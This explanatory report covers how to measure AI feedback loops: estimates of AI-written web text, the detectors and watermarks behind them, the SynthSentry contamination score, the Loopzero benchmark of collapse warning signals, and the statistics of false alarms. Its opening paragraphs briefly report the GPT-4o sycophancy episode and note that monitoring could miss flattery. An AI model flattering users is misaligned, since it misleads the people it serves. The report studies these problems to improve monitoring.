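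In both cases, the key quantity was easy to measure once someone thought to measure it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and offer some users an early trial version. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change an average. After the creature-word episode, OpenAI said it had new tools for auditing model behaviour. Anthropic comes closer to continuous monitoring because it repeats the same self-conversation test on successive models. None of these accounts gives alarm thresholds or false-alarm rates.

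If a developer tracked 50,000 words and each set off an alarm by chance once in 1,000 releases, there would be about 50 false alarms per release. Some words would also become more common for harmless reasons, such as the release of a film about goblins. OpenAI's investigation suggests also checking whether the training reward favours answers containing the word. A film would change what users ask about but shouldn't change how the reward ranks two answers to the same question. If this second check wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless words, independently of the first, fewer than one of the 50 false alarms would remain on average. The two checks would catch only habits that involve recognisable words, so they could miss flattery, which can take almost any form.

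## Can the return of AI text to training data be measured before it does harm?

Researchers can measure roughly how much AI text the web contains, but not yet how much it harms models trained on it. By the broadest estimate, about a quarter of crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The loop through the web is the slowest, because a model's output has to be published, crawled and selected before a later model learns from it. The evidence that it has already done any damage is weak and partly contradictory.

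### How much of the web is AI text?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the estimate of a quarter in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

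The team corrected these figures for detector errors. Let *F* be the share of pages that a detector flags, *f* the share of human pages it flags by mistake and *s* the share of AI pages it catches. The true share is then

(*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For their main detector on English text, *f* was about 4.5% and *s* about 72.5%. If such a detector flags 20% of pages, the true share is about 23%. (Their full model is more elaborate, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.)

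The team could measure the false-positive rate *f* directly, since nearly every flag on a page crawled before 2022 must be a mistake. The catch rate *s* is harder to measure because nobody has a set of web pages known to be AI-written, so the team estimated it from collections of labelled texts, largely by models from 2023. If the detector catches only 60% of AI pages on today's web, the same 20% flag rate would mean a true share of 28%. The published 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore looks too narrow, especially as the second detector was hardly better than chance on web pages.

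*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used a simpler count and found signs of AI writing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share much higher, at 32.8% for pages only in English and 20.2% for pages that mix English with another language. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same open detector, made by Pangram.

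Correcting for detector errors doesn't close the gap. The Pew team's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so if it catches 72.5% of AI pages, the formula raises their estimate from 10% to 12.6%. Visokay's team also excluded pages with little text and apparently set a more sensitive threshold, but it is unclear how much either choice matters. For now, the AI share of English pages is uncertain by a factor of about two.

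New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English sites by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and found that by mid-2025 about 35% of new sites were AI-written or AI-assisted. The Pew study also found 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they may not be typical. All three studies rely mainly on Pangram's detectors, so their agreement on a rising trend is not fully independent.

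### Scientific papers and encyclopedias

In scientific papers, one can estimate AI use from changes in vocabulary without judging any single text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 style words, such as "delves", that became more common after ChatGPT appeared. Going by the trend from 2018 to 2022, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be at least

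(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%.

Repeating the calculation with groups of words gives higher minimums. The highest reliable minimum was 68% for abstracts in December 2025 and 53% for abstracts over the whole year, each with a standard error of 1 to 2 points. For full papers, it was 89% in December. In simulated data, the method recovered the true share to within 2 points. However, it assumes that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend. The estimate is too high if people pick up AI vocabulary from what they read, and too low if they avoid it.

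Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimates that around 10% of 2024 papers show signs of AI involvement. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31% for biomedical abstracts in the same year and argue that many earlier methods gave only lower bounds. Estimates also vary by field. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), AI had modified 22.5% of the content of computer science abstracts by September 2024, but only 7.7% in mathematics. For civil and environmental engineering, *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives a conservative estimate of 18.8% of abstracts in 2025.

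The evidence for encyclopedias is older and more limited. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found passages likely to be AI-generated in over 5% of new Wikipedia articles. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written articles, those errors would make up more than a third of the flagged articles. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, a practice that predates language models and began with simple programs filling in census results. Text from such programs may be repetitive, but it doesn't feed a language model's output to later models.

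### Why a share of pages is not a share of training data

A training set contains old pages as well as new ones, and developers keep only part of what they crawl. Suppose 24% of crawled pages are AI text. If a filter keeps 30% of the human pages and 10% of the AI pages, the AI share drops to 9.5%. If it keeps 10% of the human pages and 30% of the AI pages, the share rises to 49%.

Filtering could lower or raise the share of AI text in training data. A filter that favours well-connected sites would lower it, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central domains and 27.5% of pages from the least central. They found it on about 6% of government and university pages. But a filter that favours fluent, well-organised writing might raise the share. Developers also add books, code and synthetic data of their own, which web surveys can't measure.

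A detector also doesn't measure how much new information a page contains. A biologist who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract may be reporting an experiment that isn't in any model's training data. In the terms used earlier, the content is fresh data even though the wording isn't. A detector would count both that abstract and a page generated from a one-line prompt as AI text, although the generated page may add nothing new.

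### How detectors work, and how they age

The estimates above use either classifiers, which judge one text at a time, or statistics over a whole corpus. Pangram's classifiers learn from labelled examples, while Binoculars, the second detector in Visokay's study, checks how predictable a text is to two related language models. Classifiers are more reliable on average than on individual texts. The Pew Research Center ran two versions of Pangram on 62,370 pages, and they agreed on 96%, mostly pages that neither version flagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. If both versions flagged equally many pages, these numbers imply that they both flagged fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

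Corpus statistics average out such errors, but can't tell a developer which documents to remove.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in the text it generates. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one half. About 50% of the words in human text come from the favoured half. If the share in a 200-word text is 65%, that is 4.2 standard errors above chance. If an editor replaces half the words, the expected share falls to 57.5%, which is 2.1 standard errors above chance. Watermarking works only if developers use it, and Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent.

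They see more promise in *provenance records*, which are cryptographically signed statements of where a text came from. A valid record can support a claim that a person wrote a text, but a missing record doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it, and old pages have no records.

Detectors also go out of date as models and habits change. In Dolezal's tests, the Pangram classifier missed text from two old OpenAI models, although it performed well on newer chat models. It could also miss text from a future model with an unfamiliar style. Visokay and colleagues tested Pangram and Binoculars on essays and scientific texts that people had written with an AI. Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%. If writers switched from generating whole pages to editing with AI, measurements made with Binoculars would show a fall in AI use that hadn't happened.

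### SynthSentry

Instead of counting AI pages, a developer could test whether a collection of text as a whole looks abnormal before training on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score based on three features:

- how varied the vocabulary is, measured as the number of different words divided by the total;
- how steeply frequency falls from common phrases to rare ones;
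- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is, since they tend to agree more on AI text.

The score is the distance between the collection's features **f** and the average **μ** of clean human text:

*s* = √((**f** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**)).

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary together, so that related features don't count twice. For example, if two features are each 2 standard deviations from normal, the distance is 2.8 if they are independent but only 2.1 if their correlation is 0.9.

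The tests were tiny. The first used 36 collections of 20 documents, made by mixing clean sentences with repetitive hand-written templates. The score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of contamination, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. Crude repetition is easy to detect from vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence about fluent AI text. In a second test, with text from four small models, the probability that an AI document scored higher than a human one ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Leaving models related to the generator out of the scoring panel changed that probability by at most 0.08, which is within the noise for 12 documents of each kind.

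The most useful result is that false alarms stayed close to the 5% target when the alarm level was set with 100 clean documents that were not used to define normal text. The rate was then between 4.4% and 6.7% in each of the six types of text. When the level was set with the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the rate was 21% for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. But except for the source code, the clean documents were generated from templates, so real human writing could produce more false alarms.

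Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% contaminated and trained a small model on it. The model learned all eight facts when the contamination was hand-written and seven when another model had written it, so there was almost no damage to repair. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the collection made things worse, because it deleted some of the facts.

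The SynthSentry team planned to test text from several generations of retraining and to compare the score with existing detectors, but did neither. SynthSentry is therefore a possible measure of exposure to AI text, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts collapse. It uses only the training data, unlike SIGMA's spectral measure, which tracks a model's answers.

### How much harm would a given exposure do?

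The share of AI text in training data is a risk factor, and its effect depends on what the next model does with that text. The equation used for the creature words gives a rough idea of this effect. In it, each model inherits a fraction of its predecessor's excess use of a word. If the next model exactly copies the word's frequency in its training data, that fraction equals the AI share of the data.

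At an AI share of 24%, the excess therefore levels off 32% higher than it would without the loop, and at 50% it levels off twice as high. At 24%, the excess would grow without limit only if each pass through the loop amplified the habit more than fourfold.

If AI text never mentioned a rare fact, data that are 24% AI text would still contain that fact at 76% of its original frequency. This calculation suggests that AI text at current levels distorts training data gradually. But it does not account for falsehoods that AI text adds, and AI text could make up a far higher share of writing on a specialised subject than of the web as a whole.

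Some of those falsehoods can be counted. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked for references to papers that don't exist. By August 2025, such references made up an estimated 0.39% of all references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, two sites where authors post papers before or without journal publication. The rise in these references is consistent with language models being a major cause. Their share is a better candidate for a damage signal than the share of AI text, because anyone can check a reference against a library catalogue. However, it shows damage to the literature, and a model trained on these papers won't necessarily become less accurate.

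### Is writing becoming more alike?

Falling diversity would be a more general sign of damage. Dolezal and colleagues found that new websites became more similar in meaning as the AI share rose, with a correlation of 0.47 across months. Writing style and factual errors showed no significant relationship with the AI share. With about 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The correlation with similarity is also less certain than it looks, because any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated.

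AI sites were 33% more similar to one another than human sites were, but an average over the whole web would barely show the difference. When AI sites make up 35% of the total, only 12% of pairs consist of two AI sites. If the other pairs are as similar as pairs of human sites, average similarity rises by 4%. Anyone looking for early signs of lost diversity should therefore measure particular subjects or groups of sites.

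Research on whether AI makes news more uniform is mixed. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a study by Ansari and colleagues of more than 40,000 articles, which found that style had become more uniform, especially in local media. But *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) explains that when many outlets repeat the same agency report, AI rewriting can increase diversity by pulling articles away from that common version.

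Convergence can also be harmless. Holzwarth and colleagues found that biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used to contain far fewer of the marker words but had nearly caught up by 2025. Researchers who get help with their English will write more like native speakers, whether or not their ideas become less varied.

### Are models becoming more alike?

If developers train on one another's output, their models might also converge. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to this possibility by reporting that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, many models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into just two clusters.

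Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results and did not find the two-cluster pattern, whether they plotted the answers, grouped them by computer or labelled what each one compared time to. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two answers to the same request will naturally be more alike. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Three of them also co-wrote the position paper that doubts catastrophic collapse, so a check by another group would be welcome.

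Any remaining similarity could have causes other than recursion. Developers train on much of the same human text, use similar methods to make models helpful, and may reward the same kinds of answer. Measuring similarity once can't distinguish these causes from recursion. Similarity would be a warning sign of recursion only if it grew over successive models, and grew most in subjects where AI text makes up most of the new training data.

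### What continued progress can and can't rule out

The most capable models kept improving through 2026 while the amount of AI text on the web rose, which is good evidence against a visible general collapse so far. But developers select and filter their data, and they also improved their training methods and used more computing power, which could hide harm from AI text. If those changes raised a test score by 10 points and AI text lowered it by 2, the score would still go up by 8.

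Dolezal and colleagues expect any harm to fall on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of existing text. Later stages mostly use newly created data or feedback from a task, and could hide the damage by improving the model in other ways, so the best time to test for it would be straight after pretraining. A developer could train two models identically, one on web pages from before 2022 and one on recent pages, and compare their accuracy on rare facts that both sets of pages should contain. A gap would not prove that AI text was the cause, because the web has changed in other ways since 2022. Removing suspected AI pages from the recent set and repeating the test would help to separate the effect of AI text from that of the other changes.

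## What happened when warning signals were tested at a fixed false-alarm rate?

No detector passed Loopzero, the only benchmark that has tested warning signals for recursive systems at a fixed false-alarm rate. David Mullett, an independent researcher, published it as a preprint in 2026. He tested standard detectors as well as his own. Their failure is weaker evidence against warning signals than it sounds, because his rule also rejects detectors that alarm too rarely, and the settings he tried were coarse. But the benchmark doesn't provide good evidence that any of the signals works, either.

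*Feature Lottery?* (2026) shows why false alarms need counting. When an image model trained on unusually small batches, a proposed warning signal distinguished it from a healthy run by the second pass through the data, while the difference in training loss was still within the noise. But by the fiftieth pass, the small-batch run was more accurate than the healthy one, at 70% against 55%, so an alarm would have been false. The experiment had one run for each type of failure, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

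### Three signals and a theorem

Mullett hypothesizes that before a recursive system collapses, its gain rises, its disturbances persist instead of fading, and its diversity falls.

The preprint also contains a short proof, which Mullett checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. It concerns preorders, which are rankings that allow ties and items that can't be compared. In any such ranking, Mullett proves, it is impossible that

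*x* < *y* ≤ *z* ≤ *x*.

*x* can't be below *y* if *y* is no higher than *z* and *z* is no higher than *x*, because *x* would then be below itself. Similarly, someone who climbs one stair and never steps down can't end up back where they started.

The theorem is correct, but it has no terms for gain, persistence or diversity, and it implies nothing about when a system will fail. Applying it to a real system requires showing that the system's measurements form the right kind of ranking, which Lean did not check. Mullett calls the link between the theorem and the measurements "empirical, not derived", so the case for the three signals depends entirely on the data.

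### The 3–7% rule

To compare detectors at similar false-alarm rates, Loopzero counts a detector only if it alarms on 3% to 7% of the controls. Mullett fixed this range in advance, along with the settings to try for each standard detector.

He tested six standard detectors. Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation are the classical indicators. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley add up small departures from the normal level until the total passes a limit. The matrix profile looks for stretches of a series that resemble no other stretch, and permutation entropy measures how varied the pattern of ups and downs is.

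Mullett's own detector compares the three signals with their usual ranges. The preregistered version sets the limits at the 95th percentile for gain and persistence and the 5th for diversity. If an alarm requires all three signals to pass their limits at once, and the signals vary independently, only one measurement in 8,000 would trigger it by chance. Mullett describes this version as deliberately strict, and it never raised an alarm in either dataset.

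He has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that has filed a provisional patent application on related monitoring methods. To his credit, he prominently reports that his own detector failed.

### Two days of market crisis

Markets can be recursive because some trades respond to price changes and then cause more of them. For example, suppose a fund that pays the opposite of the daily change in volatility futures has $100 million and a bet of the same size against the futures. If the futures rise by 10%, the fund is worth $90 million but its bet has grown to $110 million. To match the two again, it has to buy back $20 million of futures, which pushes the price up further.

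The first of Loopzero's two crises, on 5 February 2018, involved this loop. The S&P 500 index of US shares fell by 4% that day, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility, had its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). ETF Stream's *BIS examination presents VIX verdict* quotes the bank's analysts, who describe a feedback loop between futures prices and the funds' purchases. One of the funds lost 84% of its value and closed. The second crisis came on 18 March 2020, when falling share prices triggered a halt in trading across the US market.

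Mullett took minute-by-minute data on six exchange-traded funds and cut each day into two-hour segments. The 16 segments from the two crisis days are the events, and 38 segments from five other days are the controls. These were the main results:

| Detector | Controls with an alarm | Events with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation, setting closest to the rule | 5 of 38 (13%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
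| Permutation entropy, closest setting that raised any alarms | 14 of 38 (37%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Mullett's detector, preregistered | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Mullett's detector, loosest exploratory setting | 9 of 38 (24%) | 3 of 16 (19%) |

With 38 controls, a detector passes only if it raises exactly two false alarms, because one is a rate of 2.6%, two are 5.3% and three are 7.9%. If the segments were independent, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise exactly two in only about 28% of such samples. Whether a detector passes also depends on how the day is divided. With one-hour segments, the autocorrelation detector alarmed on 8.0% of the controls, so it would have passed if the accepted range were 2% to 8%.

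However, a wider range would not have made these detectors useful. Every detector in the table that raised any alarms raised them more often on controls than on events. The samples are too small to show that the detectors were worse than guessing, but nothing suggests they were better. The differences in the three signals themselves were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The labels make the test harder to interpret. A crisis day counts as an event from beginning to end, but the halt on 18 March came around midday, according to Westlaw Journal, so an alarm that afternoon would count as a detection even though the halt was already over. Two of the control days, 11 and 13 March 2020, each came one trading day before a halt, on 12 March and Monday 16 March, yet an alarm on either control day would count as false.

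These two days have an advantage as controls, because a detector has to distinguish a halt from ordinary turbulence during a crisis. But the 16 event segments come from only two crises, so whichever controls are used, they are far from 16 independent failures.

### Replayed film ratings

The second dataset, MovieLens-25M, is much larger. It comes from MovieLens, a website that recommends films and collects users' ratings, and is standard in research on recommender systems. Mullett put each user's ratings in chronological order and gave the first ones to a simple recommender, which suggests films similar to those a user already likes. He held back some other films the user had rated highly, and counted the user as a case of collapse if the recommender failed to recover them within 50 update steps.

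By this definition, 35,584 of 40,339 users collapsed, or 88%, which leaves 4,755 controls. A failure this common may reflect the limits of a basic recommender, and the definition doesn't require the failure to be self-reinforcing or hard to undo. The high rate also makes alarms look accurate, since 88% of alarms raised at random would be correct.

Mullett measured how far the signals differed between collapsed users and controls with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. He chose 50 steps in advance as the main test and repeated it with 40 and 60:

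| Steps | Collapsed users | Controls | Gain | Persistence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33,777 | 6,562 | −0.21 | as predicted | as predicted |
| 50 | 35,584 | 4,755 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 60 | 36,343 | 3,996 | 0.33 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

At 50 steps, all three differences are in the predicted direction. With so many users, a *d* of 0.08 is about five standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the differences are far too small for a useful alarm. If a signal is normally distributed in both groups, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations from the controls' average. With a *d* of 0.17, the threshold is 1.475 standard deviations from the collapsed users' average, so the alarm would detect about 7% of them, compared with 5% by guessing. The best combination of the three signals would detect only about 7.6%,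 if they were independent and normally distributed.

The results also change when the replay is slightly shorter or longer. At 40 steps, gain is *lower* in users who collapse, and the difference is larger than any at 50. At 60 steps, gain has its strongest effect, but the other two signals show no clear difference. Mullett suggests that gain builds up over longer periods, while persistence and diversity are easier to distinguish over shorter ones. That is possible, and he chose 50 steps in advance, so he can't have picked that length for its results. But someone monitoring a live system wouldn't know which length applied, and a signal that changes direction between 40 and 50 steps would be hard to use.

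The length of the test also changes which users count as healthy controls. There were 1,807 fewer controls at 50 steps than at 40, presumably because that many users collapsed between steps 40 and 50. An alarm shortly before one of those collapses would be a false alarm in the 40-step test but could be a correct warning in the 50-step test.

### Did the standard detectors really fail?

None of the six standard detectors met the rule at any of the three lengths, but this reflects the settings Mullett tried more than the detectors' ability. If a detector gives every user a score, the 4,755 controls can normally be ranked and the threshold set so that 238 of them, or 5%, are above it. Nearly any detector can therefore reach the required range, unless ties prevent it, because no threshold can separate users with the same score. The informative result is how many failures the detector finds at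 that threshold.

The benchmark's settings were too coarse to measure how the variance detector would perform at a 5% false-alarm rate. At 40 steps, the rule required between 197 and 459 false alarms. One setting apparently raised no alarms, and the next one up raised them on 3,559 controls (54%) and on every collapsed user.

Another rejected detector, the matrix profile, flagged 11.1% of the collapsed users and only 1.4% of the controls. It was rejected because its false-alarm rate was too low. If it also flagged a random 3.7% of the users it had not flagged, its false-alarm rate would rise to about 5%, which is within the rule, and its detection rate to about 14%, nearly three times the rate expected from guessing. Adding random alarms would not be a sensible way to run a monitor, but the calculation shows that a lack of skill was not why the detector missed the allowed range.

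*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes a fairer way to compare detectors. The method plots each detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every setting, then draws the upper boundary around the points. A detector below that boundary is never the best choice, no matter how serious a false alarm or a missed failure would be. Under this comparison, the matrix profile's result would count in its favour.

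Mullett's own detector also did better with looser settings. He extended the original list of settings down to the median, so that a signal only had to be on the unfavourable side of its usual midpoint. This version alarmed on 9.2% of the collapsed users and 1.5% of the controls at 40 steps, 7.5% and 0.23% at 50, and 5.5% and 0.05% at 60. It still never alarmed on as many as 3% of the controls.

A ratio of about 33 to 1 and the tiny average differences at 50 steps can both be true if a small group of users shows a strong combination of signals and most of the others show none. That would be useful, but Mullett labels this analysis exploratory, and it needs a test on new data with the setting fixed beforehand. At 40 and 60 steps, four of the six standard detectors never had a false-alarm rate as low as his detector's, which he presents as a structural finding. But this result depends on the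 settings in the list, and a low false-alarm rate is no advantage in itself.

### Different data for different detectors

The detectors in the film test also used different data. Mullett's used gain, persistence and diversity, while the standard ones used a single series for each user that tracked runs of failures to recover the held-back films. The comparison therefore can't show whether one method is better, because the difference in results could come from the data. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require running the standard detectors on each of Mullett's three signals, and his percentile method on the series of failures.

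The series that the standard detectors received is also closely related to the definition of collapse, since a user counts as collapsed when the recommender fails to recover those films. This may be why one setting of the variance detector raised an alarm for every collapsed user. It also casts doubt on the matrix profile's good result, because that detector may have been responding to the failure as it happened. The reported rates count users with an alarm and don't show how long before the collapse the alarm came.

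### Is there a loop in the film data?

Nobody saw the recommendations during the replay, and the ratings were already fixed, so a bad suggestion could not change what a user watched or rated next. In a deployed system, users' reactions to recommendations close the feedback loop.

The order of the ratings is a poor guide to when users watched the films. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, analysed 24,812 users from the same dataset and found that 49% had entered all their ratings within a single day and nearly 86% within five days. Most people were recording films they had already seen. In 7.5% of cases, a rating had the same time stamp as another by the same user, so their order is unknown. Fifty steps of replay may therefore cover ratings that a user entered in one evening.

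MovieLens also influenced the ratings by choosing which films to recommend. Fan and colleagues note that its default method, like the one in the replay, recommends films similar to those the user has rated highly. The data therefore reflect a real feedback loop between users and the website, which differs from the one Mullett simulated.

Falling diversity is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show that a recommender caused the fall or that anything has failed. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of online shopping and music streaming, retraining the recommender every month. They varied the share of choices that followed recommendations from 0% to 100%. Individual users' choices became less diverse over time at every level, including 0%, where recommendations had no influence, partly because the simulated users often returned to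 earlier choices.

Comparing users only at the end of the same simulation gives a different impression. In the music data, users who followed more recommendations had more diverse listening, even though diversity had fallen in every group. Loopzero compares collapsed users with controls in a similar way, so lower diversity among the collapsed users could mean that their tastes were narrow from the start. Barlacchi and colleagues avoided datasets of ratings because a rating is a one-off judgement, while a loop depends on repeated choices.

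Several controls could show whether the signals in the film data are related to recursion. Researchers could replace the recommender with one that suggests random films or always the most popular ones, or they could shuffle the order of each user's ratings. If the signals still distinguished collapsed users from the rest, the feedback loop could not be the explanation. Mullett lists such controls as future work in the preprint and acknowledges that claims about a recursive mechanism require them.

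### The language-model check

Mullett also looked for the three signals in the OPT-125m experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. He read the perplexity values off the published charts for five runs with no original text and five with 10% of the original text. He used generation 0 as the control and counted generations 1 to 9 as the event. He treats this as a check on the direction of the signals and did not test any detector on these data.

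All three signals moved as he had predicted, but he calculated all three from perplexity, the measure that shows the failure itself. Gain was the change in the rate of change:

perplexity now − 2 × perplexity one generation ago + perplexity two generations ago.

Suppose perplexity rises from 34 to 50 and then to 52. The result in generation 2 is 52 − 100 + 34 = −14. It is large because perplexity jumped in generation 1, so the signal arrives one generation after the damage. It is also negative, whereas the hypothesis predicts rising gain. Mullett used the absolute value here, reasoning that a change in either direction can mark a shift.

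Persistence was the current rise in perplexity above the starting level, divided by the largest rise so far. In generation 1, the current rise is also the largest so far, so the signal equals 1 after any increase, even from 34 to 34.1. Diversity was one divided by the standard deviation of perplexity across the five runs, so it falls when the runs differ more. Mullett acknowledges that it doesn't measure how varied a model's output is. Perplexity had already risen by the time any of these signals could change, so none could have given a warning.

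## What evidence would show that a warning works, or that it does not?

A warning works if it goes off before most failures, rarely goes off in healthy training loops, and leaves enough time to prevent the damage. No published test has shown that a signal for recursive AI systems does all three. The experiments have too few runs, and some include no healthy loops. Settling whether a signal works for small models would take roughly a thousand training loops.

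### What a fair test requires

Researchers have to define failure independently of the signal, for example by accuracy on rare facts, and set its threshold before the runs.

Tests also need healthy loops as controls, because some signals appear in systems that are in no danger. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show the classical warning signals but never go through a critical transition. A loop with 90% fresh data would hide this problem, because it barely changes and almost no signal would give a false alarm in it. More informative controls change a lot without failing, such as a model whose entropy falls because it is learning to write about a single subject. Another useful control is a model trained on text from a second model that never changes, which provides synthetic data without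 a feedback loop.

Researchers must fix both the alarm level and the direction of the change before the test. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes systems that recover faster as a transition approaches, so that variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. A researcher who may count either a rise or a fall as a warning has two chances of success with every signal. To prove that the predictions had not changed, Wang published a digest of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The digests date from after the runs started but before they finished, so early results could have influenced a prediction.

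A warning rule tuned on one kind of collapse may detect only that kind. If researchers set the threshold using models that became repetitive, they should also test the rule on models that became incoherent, and nobody should adjust it after seeing those models.

A new signal also has to beat the rules a developer would use anyway, such as an alarm when perplexity on human text rises 10% above its lowest value. The comparison is fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026), plain autocorrelation had exactly as many false alarms and detections on the market data as Mullett's own detector at its loosest setting.

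Even a fixed schedule can warn as early as a measured signal. In Zhang's experiment on children's stories, the planned share of synthetic text rose in steps of 25 points and reached 100% in generation 4, which was also the median generation of the entropy alarm. The uncontrolled runs apparently followed this plan, since their synthetic share averaged 89%, the same average the plan gives over 14 generations. An alarm set to go off at the first fully synthetic generation would have had the same median lead time without measuring anything.

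The lead time must also be longer than the response time. If a developer needs one generation to obtain fresh data and another for the repair to work, an alarm one generation before failure counts as a miss. The lead time should have an upper limit too, because almost any alarm will be followed by a failure if one waits long enough.

### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Many claims about warning signals come from looking back through the record of a system that has already collapsed, finding that variance was rising, and concluding that this was a warning. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows why such evidence is unreliable.

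The prosecutor's fallacy is the error of treating the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence as the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In *People v. Collins*, a California case, an expert calculated that a randomly chosen person had a chance of less than 1 in 12 million of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But a population of millions may contain several people who match, so the chance that he was innocent was not necessarily small. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968.

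To show the same error in warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that recovers from small losses but dies out below a certain size. With *n* animals, the rates of births and deaths are

births = *Kn*² / (*n*² + *h*²), deaths = *en* + *a*.

No tipping point was approaching in the simulations, because four values stayed constant: the highest possible birth rate (*K*), the population at which births reach half that rate (*h*), the death rate per animal (*e*) and an additional loss, for example from hunting (*a*). But 266 populations still died out by chance. The article gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger total fits its statement that a chance collapse like its example occurs in 1% of simulations.

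The analysis used 500 measurements from each of 266 populations that collapsed, ending just before the collapse. Variance and autocorrelation were computed in a moving window, and Kendall's τ was used to measure their trends. Many of the trends were significantly stronger than in populations that survived under identical conditions.

Something pulls a stable population back whenever it strays, so it reaches the threshold only if several chance steps toward it come in quick succession. Such a sequence looks autocorrelated and raises the variance, and it always comes at the end of a record that stops at the collapse.

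Boettiger and Hastings argue that even though all 266 populations died out, a forecast of collapse would have been wrong at the time, because the pull towards the stable state made recovery more likely. Other populations that strayed as far usually recovered, but anyone who studies only collapses will miss them.

Cutting off the final excursion would remove the bias, but in a real system nobody knows exactly where the stable state lies. Fitting a model of an approaching fold worked better. None of the 266 fits showed a significant drift towards a threshold, though Boettiger and Hastings don't consider this method immune to the bias. The safest remedy is to run many replicates and analyse all of them.

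Reviews of failed training runs can mistake a chance trend for a warning, and this is more likely when there are many metrics. Suppose a developer logs 40 independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of showing an apparent trend before any given date. The chance that at least one shows a trend before the failure is 87%. The developer can check whether the trend was a real warning by looking for it in all the runs that went well.

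### How often an alarm is right

The court's error has an exact counterpart in monitoring. The chance of an alarm before a collapse is the detection rate, but an operator needs the chance of a collapse after an alarm. Let *b* be the share of monitored periods that precede a collapse, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, here counted per period. Then the share of alarms that are right is

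*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose that 1% of periods precede a collapse, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other periods. Of 10,000 periods, 100 precede a collapse and 80 of those trigger an alarm. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms, so only 80 of 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct. In a laboratory trial with equal numbers of healthy and failing periods, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the field, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8%.

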